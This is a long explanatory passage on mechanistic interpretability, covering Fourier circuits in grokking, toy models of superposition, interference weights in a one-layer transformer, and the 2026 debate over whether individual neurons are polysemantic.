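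cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The final weights then give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The model adds up the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, its scores add up to about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

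Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the parameters by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. The weights that convert input numbers into vectors contained only six sizable frequencies, and later parts of the model used five of them. The matrix of combined weights from neurons to answers consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at those five frequencies. Removing everything else changed the matrix by less than 0.55% of its size.

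For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the activation. The output weights of the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 also consisted almost entirely of that frequency. However, cos(w(a + b)) was a direction across many neurons, so the neurons specialized in a frequency without each representing a complete feature.

The model also used these directions. Removing all ten of them, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, from the MLP activations raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Keeping only those ten cut the original loss by half.

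They calculated two more losses throughout training to see when the features had formed. For restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the model's output. For excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Together, these losses divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The model fitted the training pairs without the five frequencies |
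| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly and the weights shrank sharply |

During circuit formation, the model came to rely on the five frequencies for pairs it already answered correctly. Its general solution was therefore forming in the weights for thousands of epochs before it visibly affected test accuracy.

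Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, drove this change. The memorized solution already fitted the training pairs, but the rotation method fits them with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it over memorization. Nanda and colleagues used settings that shrank each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that received no gradient would halve about every 693 steps. The models did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization.

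A network can learn the Fourier solution without the sudden jump of grokking. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared a network that grokked modular addition with one that learned it steadily, and most neurons in both responded to a single frequency. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found sparse frequencies in recurrent networks too. The number of frequencies can vary. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a study of how the choice of learning rule affects the solution, two networks that learned addition modulo 31 both relied on a small set of frequencies, but one relied on more than the other.

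### What theory does not yet explain

Nanda and colleagues needed the finished model's frequencies to calculate their two losses, so they could trace the features only after training. They say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen. Their analysis also took a lot of manual work on a very small model.

Exact mathematical accounts exist mainly for networks that are linear in their inputs, which cannot form thresholds, or linear in their parameters, which do not learn features. Simon and colleagues list several models that avoid both simplifications, including some for modular arithmetic, but each covers a narrow case and no framework unites them. Most of these theories also assume very simple data. Photographs and text have far more structure, and theorists don't yet know which parts of it determine what a network learns.

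There is also no agreed mathematical definition of a feature. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. Simon and colleagues consider it an open problem to derive these assumptions from how training works, or to find out when they fail. They also ask in what sense large models that start from different random weights learn similar features, and note that the field has no single measure of similarity.

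Some researchers consider it nearly hopeless to track individual parameters in large models, and expect a successful theory to describe averages over many weights and inputs. Such a theory might predict how quickly a language model's loss falls, or which directions a layer amplifies overall, without predicting which neurons will detect a given word.

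## How many features share the same weights

A layer with 100 neurons can represent at most 100 features if their directions must all be at right angles to one another. Networks can exceed this limit by giving features directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others also appear slightly active.

### A network with too few dimensions

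Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. It compresses a list of feature strengths, x, into a shorter vector, h, and then tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction in which it wrote it. Before the ReLU, the output for feature i is

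|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term comes from the feature itself, and the sum is the interference from other features. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to Wᵢ adds nothing to this interference.

The researchers invented the data, so they knew what the true features were. Each feature was 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared difference between x and x′, and some features counted for more than others.

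"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network that had only two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

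This depends on the ReLU. In a version without it, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Representing another feature reduces the first sum, but any overlap, positive or negative, increases the second. Elhage and colleagues point out that a linear network therefore never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, negative overlap costs nothing as long as only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the negative output into zero.

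### Why the features must be rare

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. If their weights are 1 and −1, a positive h stands for the first feature and a negative h for the second. An input of (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8, and the network correctly outputs (0.8, 0). But an input of (0.8, 0.8) gives h = 0, and the network outputs (0, 0).

Suppose the two features are equally important and each is active with probability p, independently of the other. The shared dimension causes errors only when both are active, and the average loss is p²/3. The network could instead store the first feature perfectly and always output the average value of the second, for a loss of p/3 − p²/4. When p is 0.1, sharing gives a loss of 0.003 and dropping the second feature gives 0.031. When p is 0.8, sharing gives 0.213 and dropping gives 0.107. Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about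 0.57, and dropping does when p is above it.

A less important feature has to be rarer to be worth including. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the crossover falls to p = 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues compared such solutions mathematically and trained ten networks for each combination of frequency and importance. Both the calculations and the trained networks switched abruptly between three outcomes. The network either ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition with the first, or gave it the whole dimension.

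### Five features in two dimensions

The five feature directions form a regular pentagon, so each is 72 degrees from its neighbours. If each has length 1, neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.309 and the others by cos 144° = −0.809. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, it adds 0.309 to the outputs for features 2 and 5 and −0.809 to those for features 3 and 4.

The ReLU removes the negative leaks. A negative bias can remove the positive ones, but it also lowers the output for feature 1, so the weights have to grow to make up for it. If c is the factor that multiplies every entry of WᵀW, the network needs

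c + b = 1

0.309c + b = 0

The solution is c = 1.447 and b = −0.447.

| Step | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 5 | Features 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with feature 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| Multiplied by 1.447 | 1.447 | 0.447 | −1.171 |
| With the bias added | 1 | 0 | −1.618 |
| After the ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network now recovers any one of the five features without error. The bias acts as a threshold of 0.447, just high enough to block the leak from one neighbour.

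Two leaks can exceed this threshold. The next table shows what happens when features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are both active.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of overlaps | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features whose arrows are 144 degrees apart are both active, the network outputs 0 for each of them and 0.447 for feature 2, the inactive feature between them. The two arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly halfway between them, so h is the same as if feature 2 alone were active at strength 0.618. Neither a different bias nor a later layer would make these two inputs distinguishable. If two neighbours are active instead, the network detects both but outputs 1.447 for each.

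The pentagon's squared error averages 1.3 over all ten pairs of features. A network that stored two features perfectly and ignored the other three would do slightly better on pairs, averaging 1.2, but much worse on single features, where its average error would be 0.6 and the pentagon's is 0. The pentagon is therefore a good solution only if features usually occur alone. Among inputs that contain any feature, 90% contain exactly one when each feature is active 5% of the time, but only 16% do when each is active half the time.

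With a bias of −0.447, the output is exact only for a feature at full strength. A feature at strength 0.5 comes out as 0.276, and one below 0.309 comes out as 0. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and one feature is active, these settings give an average squared error of 0.032. With no bias and c = 1, the error is 0.064, all of it from leaks. The intermediate settings c = 1.2 and b = −0.2 lower the error to 0.018. As with the three-pixel neuron, the best bias balances missed features against false alarms. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained pentagons had slightly negative biases, with directions a little longer than 1 to compensate.

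### Which features overlap

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/2. In the pentagon, the squared overlaps add up to 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so D = 2/5 for each feature, and the five together fill the two dimensions.

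The researchers then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The features' dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, including 1/2, 2/3 and 2/5, which correspond to opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The networks had divided their dimensions among small groups of features, and each feature interfered only with others in its group. This limits how many features can interfere with any one output.

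The arrangement also depends on how often features occur and which ones occur together. When one of the pentagon's five features was made more frequent, the others moved away from it. When it was made about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. Features that always appeared together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never did tended to get opposite ones. The two-feature calculation would suggest this, since opposite directions do harm only when both features are active. If there was no room for two correlated features, the network sometimes merged them into one direction, (a + b)/√2.

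Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly a peculiarity of the toy model. The features in a real network differ in frequency and importance, so regular shapes are less likely. A real network also has much more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Leaks between features still add up. With random directions in 3,000 dimensions, 100 other features active at strength 1 would leak a total of about 0.18 into a typical output, which a modest threshold could block.

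The toy model proves that training can produce superposition, but not that superposition is why real neurons often respond to unrelated things.

### Interference between connections

In the toy model, WᵀW also contains a weight from every input feature to every output feature. These are virtual weights, which researchers find by multiplying the matrices between two components, and none of them is a single parameter in the model. The 10 entries in the pentagon's W determine all 25 virtual weights, so training can't set each one separately.

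The network's task is to copy each feature to its own output. With enough dimensions, the five weights from a feature to itself could be 1 and the other twenty could be 0. In the pentagon, ten of those twenty are 0.447 and the other ten are −1.171. These are interference weights, which exist only because the features share dimensions. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a 2025 paper on splitting parameters into separate mechanisms, treats each column of W as one mechanism that matters only when its feature is active.

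*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives two definitions of interference. The first compares each virtual weight with the one an ideal network would have without compression. If the ideal weight from a feature to itself is 1, then 0.447 of the pentagon's 1.447 is interference. The second is based on how removing the virtual weight changes the loss. By this definition, the 1.447 is a real weight, because without it the feature would never reach its own output.

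The −1.171 from feature 1 to feature 3 is interference under both definitions. Removing it makes no difference when feature 1 is active alone. When features 1 and 3 are both active, removing it raises the output for feature 3 from 0 to 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, the correct value.

Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but an interference weight in one network was a poor predictor of the corresponding weight in the other. They had seen a similar pattern in the weights from features to output tokens in a one-layer language model.

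In that language model, however, some interference weights were as large as real ones. To reproduce this, the researchers set a harder task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which each output depended on a random combination of inputs. The two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. The researchers couldn't find a version of this task that kept all the realistic properties once training had fully converged. They ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary, with low confidence in its claims.

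Interference weights still affect what the network computes. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network go wrong. Olah and colleagues think alignment research, the study of whether a model has the goals its developers intended, can probably ignore interference weights for the most part, but they are not fully convinced.

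Sorting the weights exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires testing each one, and the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion ordered pairs. The note therefore also tests measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on its target. Some of these found most of the weights that mattered in the toy model but missed many minor ones.

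### 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a trained language model, the one-layer transformer that contains the newline feature. They multiplied the matrices along every path between the model's 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), the transcoder's features and the output tokens. The residual stream that connects them has only 256 entries. The table shows how many virtual weights the multiplication produced from the model's 2.9 million parameters.

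| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs directly to output tokens | 21.0 million |
| Inputs directly to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to output tokens | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to output tokens, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, through four attention heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, which set how much attention one position pays to another | 104.9 million |
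| Total | 331 million |

The virtual weights reproduce the original model's calculation except where the transcoder mispredicts the MLP layer's output. The researchers add this error back for each token and do not attribute it to any weight.

A typical example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE in the title of an academic paper in the training text. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". The token "IN" affects the prediction directly, and the earlier text affects it through attention and the MLP layer. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because "E" is the only token that gets a fairly high score from all three paths.

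The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set. If this weight could be set independently, nothing in the training set would favor making it large. But the weight is the product of two vectors, one for "IN" as an input and one for "utions" as an output. Only 2.1 million parameters determine the weights for about 16.8 million token pairs, so changing the vector for "IN" would change its weights to all 4,096 output tokens.

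Training also does little to shrink this weight. For a token that doesn't come next, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score equals the probability the model gave it. Other paths lower the score for "utions" so much that its probability stays small after "IN", and so does the gradient. The weight can stay large because it rarely makes a visible difference to the model's predictions.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

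Turner and colleagues separate how much a weight changes the predictions from whether the change is for the better. They call the first its effectiveness. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, this is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² P(1 − P)]

where E is the average over a large sample of text, s is the activation of the source (1 if an input token is present and 0 if not), and P is the probability that the model gives the output token.

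In an invented example, one weight from "IN" is 4 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.0001, while another is 1 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.2. Whenever "IN" is present, the first contributes 0.0008 to the average and the second contributes 0.08. The smaller weight has 100 times the effect because it acts on a token that was already plausible.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when someone removes the weight. For the same kind of weight, the change at one position in the text is

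ln(1 − P(1 − e⁻ˢʷ)) + sw   if the output token comes next

ln(1 − P(1 − e⁻ˢʷ))   if it does not

With w = 1, s = 1 and P = 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 when the token comes next and lowers it by 0.135 when it doesn't. The weight therefore helps on average if the token comes next in more than 13.5% of such cases. The token "utions" never comes next, so removing the positive weight to it always lowers the loss.

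It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The top two weights from "IN" lead to "T" and "E", and the other top weights also lead to upper-case endings.

Large virtual weights are sometimes informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights helpfully raise the scores of the partial characters and punctuation that usually follow. Another responds mostly to the ends of French words, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain near the top. For the newline feature, this ranking picks out the inhibitory weights from whitespace rather than the misleading position weights.

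To see whether this pattern held across the whole model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights and measured how helpful each was over a billion tokens. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. The middle range was a mix of helpful and harmful weights. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each of the six groups the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

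These figures are averages, and most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. A weight that is harmful on average may therefore still be useful in a few contexts.

### Removing the interference

If most virtual weights do nothing useful, removing them should leave a simpler model that works almost as well. Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on text they had not used to score the weights.

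| Weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. A rise of 0.011 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average, and a rise of 0.070 means about 7% less. The full model had a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for random guessing among the 4,096 tokens. Removing weights by effectiveness worked much better than removing the smallest ones.

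With only 15% of its virtual weights, the model still has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the original's parameter count, the model performed far worse.

A better way of choosing the weights probably wouldn't solve this. In a second sample, of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. The same share of the whole model would be about 158 million weights. Some of these averages are too close to zero to be reliable, but even without those weights, tens of per cent are still helpful.

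Most of the benefit comes from far fewer weights. The researchers added up the helpfulness of all the helpful weights in the sample and estimated that keeping 2.43% of all the weights would preserve 90% of the total, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. Even 2.43% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. Preserving 90% of the total also doesn't guarantee 90% of the model's performance, because the researchers measured each weight's effect by removing only that weight. If two weights do the same job, removing either one could have little effect, even if removing both would harm performance.

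### Whether the basis is wrong

Turner and colleagues suspect that so many weights remain because their description of the model uses the wrong units. The same calculation can need many connections in one basis (choice of units) and few in another.

For example, suppose any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. If each connection runs directly from one token to another, this rule takes a million weights. With a unit for "a word has just ended", it takes 1,000 weights into the unit and 1,000 out of it. All the million direct weights might be helpful, so testing the weights for helpfulness would not reveal the simpler rule. Turner and colleagues give languages and parts of speech as other things such units could possibly represent.

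Their units are imperfect. Several of the transcoder's features respond to unrelated things, and each attention head probably does more than one job. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is better evidence of interference because it involves only two tokens from the model's vocabulary, not the transcoder. But the researchers have not found a basis in which the whole model becomes simple, so this explanation remains a conjecture. The model might also rely on millions of weak associations that no basis would reduce to a short list. Other researchers are trying to find better units by decomposing the parameters themselves, or to avoid the problem by training models whose weights are mostly zero.

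### How far one small model can show this

The model's simplicity makes the measurements possible but limits how far they apply. Because the model has no normalization, each virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices. In most language models, normalization rescales the stream by an amount that depends on the text, so the same virtual weight has a larger effect in some contexts than in others. The model also has only one layer, so it has no paths from one MLP layer to the next.

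The model was still improving when training stopped after a single pass through about 98 million tokens. Longer training might have reduced some of the harmful weights, but this could be slow because the gradient on a weight such as the one to "utions" is small.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that a larger model can learn parts of the data that a smaller one would miss even with unlimited training data. A larger model has more dimensions but may also have more features to fit into them, so it might not simply contain the same connections with less interference.

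Larger models show signs of the same problem. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, researchers had earlier found many virtual weights between features that never fired together across millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights but had no further evidence. Measuring the weights' helpfulness would provide that evidence, but this takes a lot of computation even in the one-layer model. Turner and colleagues say that neither of their measures scales well to the largest models, except perhaps for weights that lead directly to output tokens.

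## Whether one neuron stands for one feature

When features share dimensions, a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. This neuron fires for cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues concluded that these images have nothing in common. When they adjusted pictures to make the neuron fire strongly, they got whiskers and cats' eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They suspected that superposition was the cause. They added that such neurons make circuits hard to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relationships.

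Superposition is one explanation for the observation that neurons are polysemantic. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, two neurons might represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are perpendicular, so there is no superposition, but each neuron still responds to both features.

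People who ask whether a neuron stands for one feature may want to know whether the inputs that make it fire all share a property, whether it contributes only one concept to the output in any given context, or whether it is a useful unit of explanation. A neuron that fires on varied inputs might still contribute only one concept in each context. Even if every neuron were simple in both its inputs and its effects, a list of neurons might still not explain what the network does.

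### The shape that cats and cars share

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew its reading of the cat-and-car neuron in October 2026. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that he calls a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the standard examples of polysemanticity. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he describes looking again at the images that most strongly activate the neuron, asking what single thing they might show, and deciding that it was a V shape.

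The neuron also responds to images that contain neither a cat nor a car, such as fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

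These cases matter because almost any two images have something in common. If someone finds a shared property by looking at the images that activate a neuron most strongly, that property is weak evidence until it predicts how the neuron responds to other images. The flames and the dobermann fit the prediction, but sorting several hundred images blind, as was done for the curve detectors, would be a stronger test. The V shape also fits faces and car fronts more easily than it fits furry legs.

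A neuron can detect a shape that cats and cars share, yet respond more strongly to cats and cars than to other things with that shape. For example, a ReLU neuron could have a weight of 3 on "V shape", weights of 1 on "cat details" and "car details", and a bias of −2.

| Image | V shape | Cat details | Car details | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped flame | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
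| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Round cat face | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Looking only at the strongest activations suggests that the neuron detects cats and cars, but all the images that activate it share a V shape. With a bias of −3.5, the neuron would stop firing for the flame and respond only to cats and cars, even though most of its input would still come from the V shape.

Cammarata now seems to hold a similar view. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

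Cammarata also disputes the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons would have to recover it from that combination. He says that none do, and he knows of no other published circuit that would show superposition.

If he is right, the original circuit is no longer evidence that networks use superposition. That wouldn't affect the evidence from toy models, where researchers knew the true features and could see them overlap. Gorton's autoencoders also found some evidence of superposition in InceptionV1 itself. They found curves in orientations that no single neuron in the layer covered, although those results were preliminary too.

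### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then adds related ones as training continues. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The two explanations predict different groupings of features within a neuron. Under superposition, a network can put any features together if they rarely occur at the same time, so one can infer almost nothing about their meanings from the grouping. Under recursive generalization, each new meaning should be close to one the neuron already had. To check this, Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret of those he could find. He reports that they took on meanings close to the ones they already had.

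One reason to expect such growth is that training can directly strengthen a ReLU neuron's response only to inputs that already make it fire a little. But an accidental overlap between features can also make a neuron fire, so this alone doesn't favour either explanation.

Even if each step is sensible, a neuron can end up with meanings that have little in common. Suppose the finished neuron fired equally for the "iy" in "Riyadh" and for "do it yourself". Its history would explain why, but a later neuron that received only its activation couldn't distinguish the two. The problem of the 25 possible connections would remain, though related meanings might often require the same response.

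Some neurons seem to respond to a mixture of features only because researchers don't understand the input. In another passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again.

Cammarata blames much of the disorder in InceptionV1 on its architecture. He and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He reports that after later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret, even with the same model size and training data. If so, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original layer was hard to interpret.

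He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If unrelated features shared neurons because there were too few neurons, the smallest versions should have the most mixtures. Instead, he says, their neurons represented broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence against superposition as the main cause in this family of networks, but it depends on someone judging whether a group of images is one broad concept or several narrow ones.

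### From 1.7% to 90%

The figures for language models also depend on this judgement. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable by their most generous measure. In another study that year, a rater scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

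Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts each neuron's two poles separately, found something very different. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

thezvi objects that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The OpenAI project used a language model to write an explanation of each neuron, then tested how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. A simple neuron could fail this test because its explanation was poor. In the Qwen3 audit, a pole could pass by having one main job, whether or not anyone could predict its activations accurately. A neuron with a different job at each pole would also count as two successes, although the whole neuron has two meanings.

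A newer audit examined the same model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata took a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons and estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning.

| Model | Year of audit | What the audit counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% |
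| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

With 500 neurons, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so the increase is too large to be due to chance. GPT-2 XL has not changed, so the increase can't be due to improvements in language models either. Most of it must come from better tools or a more lenient criterion, but we can't tell from the two audits how much each contributed.

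The result also depends on the threshold below which auditors ignore activations. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata's tool looked only at the preceding text, so it sometimes reported unrelated functions for this neuron. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next.

When he looked more closely at strong activations in small samples, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker claim than saying that each of those neurons has one meaning, because a neuron that responds to both the Titanic and steam engines would not count as an arbitrary mixture.

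Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

In the essay, Cammarata anticipates part of this objection, saying that the exact percentage depends on what people count as one thing and that why things share a neuron matters more. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to show that the groupings are not arbitrary, but it doesn't help someone who needs each neuron to stand for exactly one feature.

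### Counting roles instead of topics

Goodfire's companion paper, published on 10 November, offers a more precise way of counting. Tigges and colleagues classify a neuron's activations mainly by the computation they take part in, and only secondarily by the text's topic. They trace which earlier neurons make the neuron fire and which later neurons use its output. They call this pattern a subcircuit and group similar subcircuits into modes.

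This method can put two texts on unrelated topics in the same mode. The cat-and-car neuron would have one mode if, for both cats and cars, it received its input from the same V-shape detectors and the same later neurons used its output. It would probably have two if whiskers drove it for cats and headlights drove it for cars.

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. Neurons with several important modes had few enough to describe. But Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

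A clustering method can produce tidy groups from almost any data, so the researchers also include random directions as a baseline. If the random directions had equally few and equally clear modes, the result would reflect the method rather than anything special about neurons.

They then tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers used in three ways:

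- Detection. A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation. A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token where it fired strongly. Replacing the real activations with these estimates recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
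- Synthesis. A model used the description to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is fairly easy when the comparison text is random. The paper describes a neuron that activates on Colorado and, rarely, on tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for 2% of its activations, the description "Colorado" would miss only those 2% and could still score very well. Even "American states" might do well against random text, although it would wrongly predict that the neuron activates on Utah.

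Simulation is harder because it requires predicting from the description how strongly the neuron fires, and the score measures how much the errors affect the model's loss. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and an estimate of its activations could undo at most 0.008 of that increase. A score of 73% would mean that the simulated activations undid about 0.006. That would be a good result for a sentence or two of text, but more than a quarter of the recoverable effect would still be missing.

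The synthesis test shows that the described pattern causes the neuron to fire, much as the optimized pictures did for the curve detectors. It can't rule out that another pattern also makes the neuron fire.

### One name in two unrelated facts

A neuron that fires on varied inputs can still have a simple effect. On 23 November, Shone and Dunlap described a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires both for a prompt about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel's author is John. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John".

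The inputs have little in common except the answer. Someone who compared only the inputs could reasonably call the neuron polysemantic. An earlier automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. The neuron's output weights make its meaning much clearer.

Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. They found such neurons in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off to test their effects, so the result doesn't depend only on the output weights.

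A low rate per case doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. The same output vector can make several words more likely, but which one matters depends on the context. Suppose a neuron raises the scores of both "John" and "copper" by 1. After a question about the Gospels, it might raise the probability of "John" from 0.2 to about 0.40, and that of "copper" only from 0.0001 to about 0.0002. After a question about metals, it could raise the probability of "copper" much more than that of "John".

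Context can therefore separate two meanings that share the same weights. This makes it easier to describe a neuron's effect on a particular input, but describing its possible effects across all inputs still requires finding both meanings.

Even a rate of 1% could matter in a whole model. The outside group tested how many neurons a model needs per token and found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo needed about 105,000. If 1% of these contributed two unrelated concepts, each token would involve about 1,000 mixed contributions. This only indicates the scale, because the sampled cases may not represent all those neurons.

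### Neurons that transcoders rediscover

Researchers train transcoders largely because they expect individual neurons to be too mixed to interpret. If a transcoder's features turn out to be individual neurons, part of that effort is unnecessary. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this on 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

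To compare a gated neuron with a transcoder feature, they needed a single input direction for each pole. When the gate is wide open, the activation is close to the product of the gate and up sums:

(g·x)(u·x) = ¼[((g + u)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)²]

The activation is therefore strongly positive when the input extends far along g + u, and strongly negative when it extends far along g − u. Each pole has one input direction and one output direction, like a transcoder feature.

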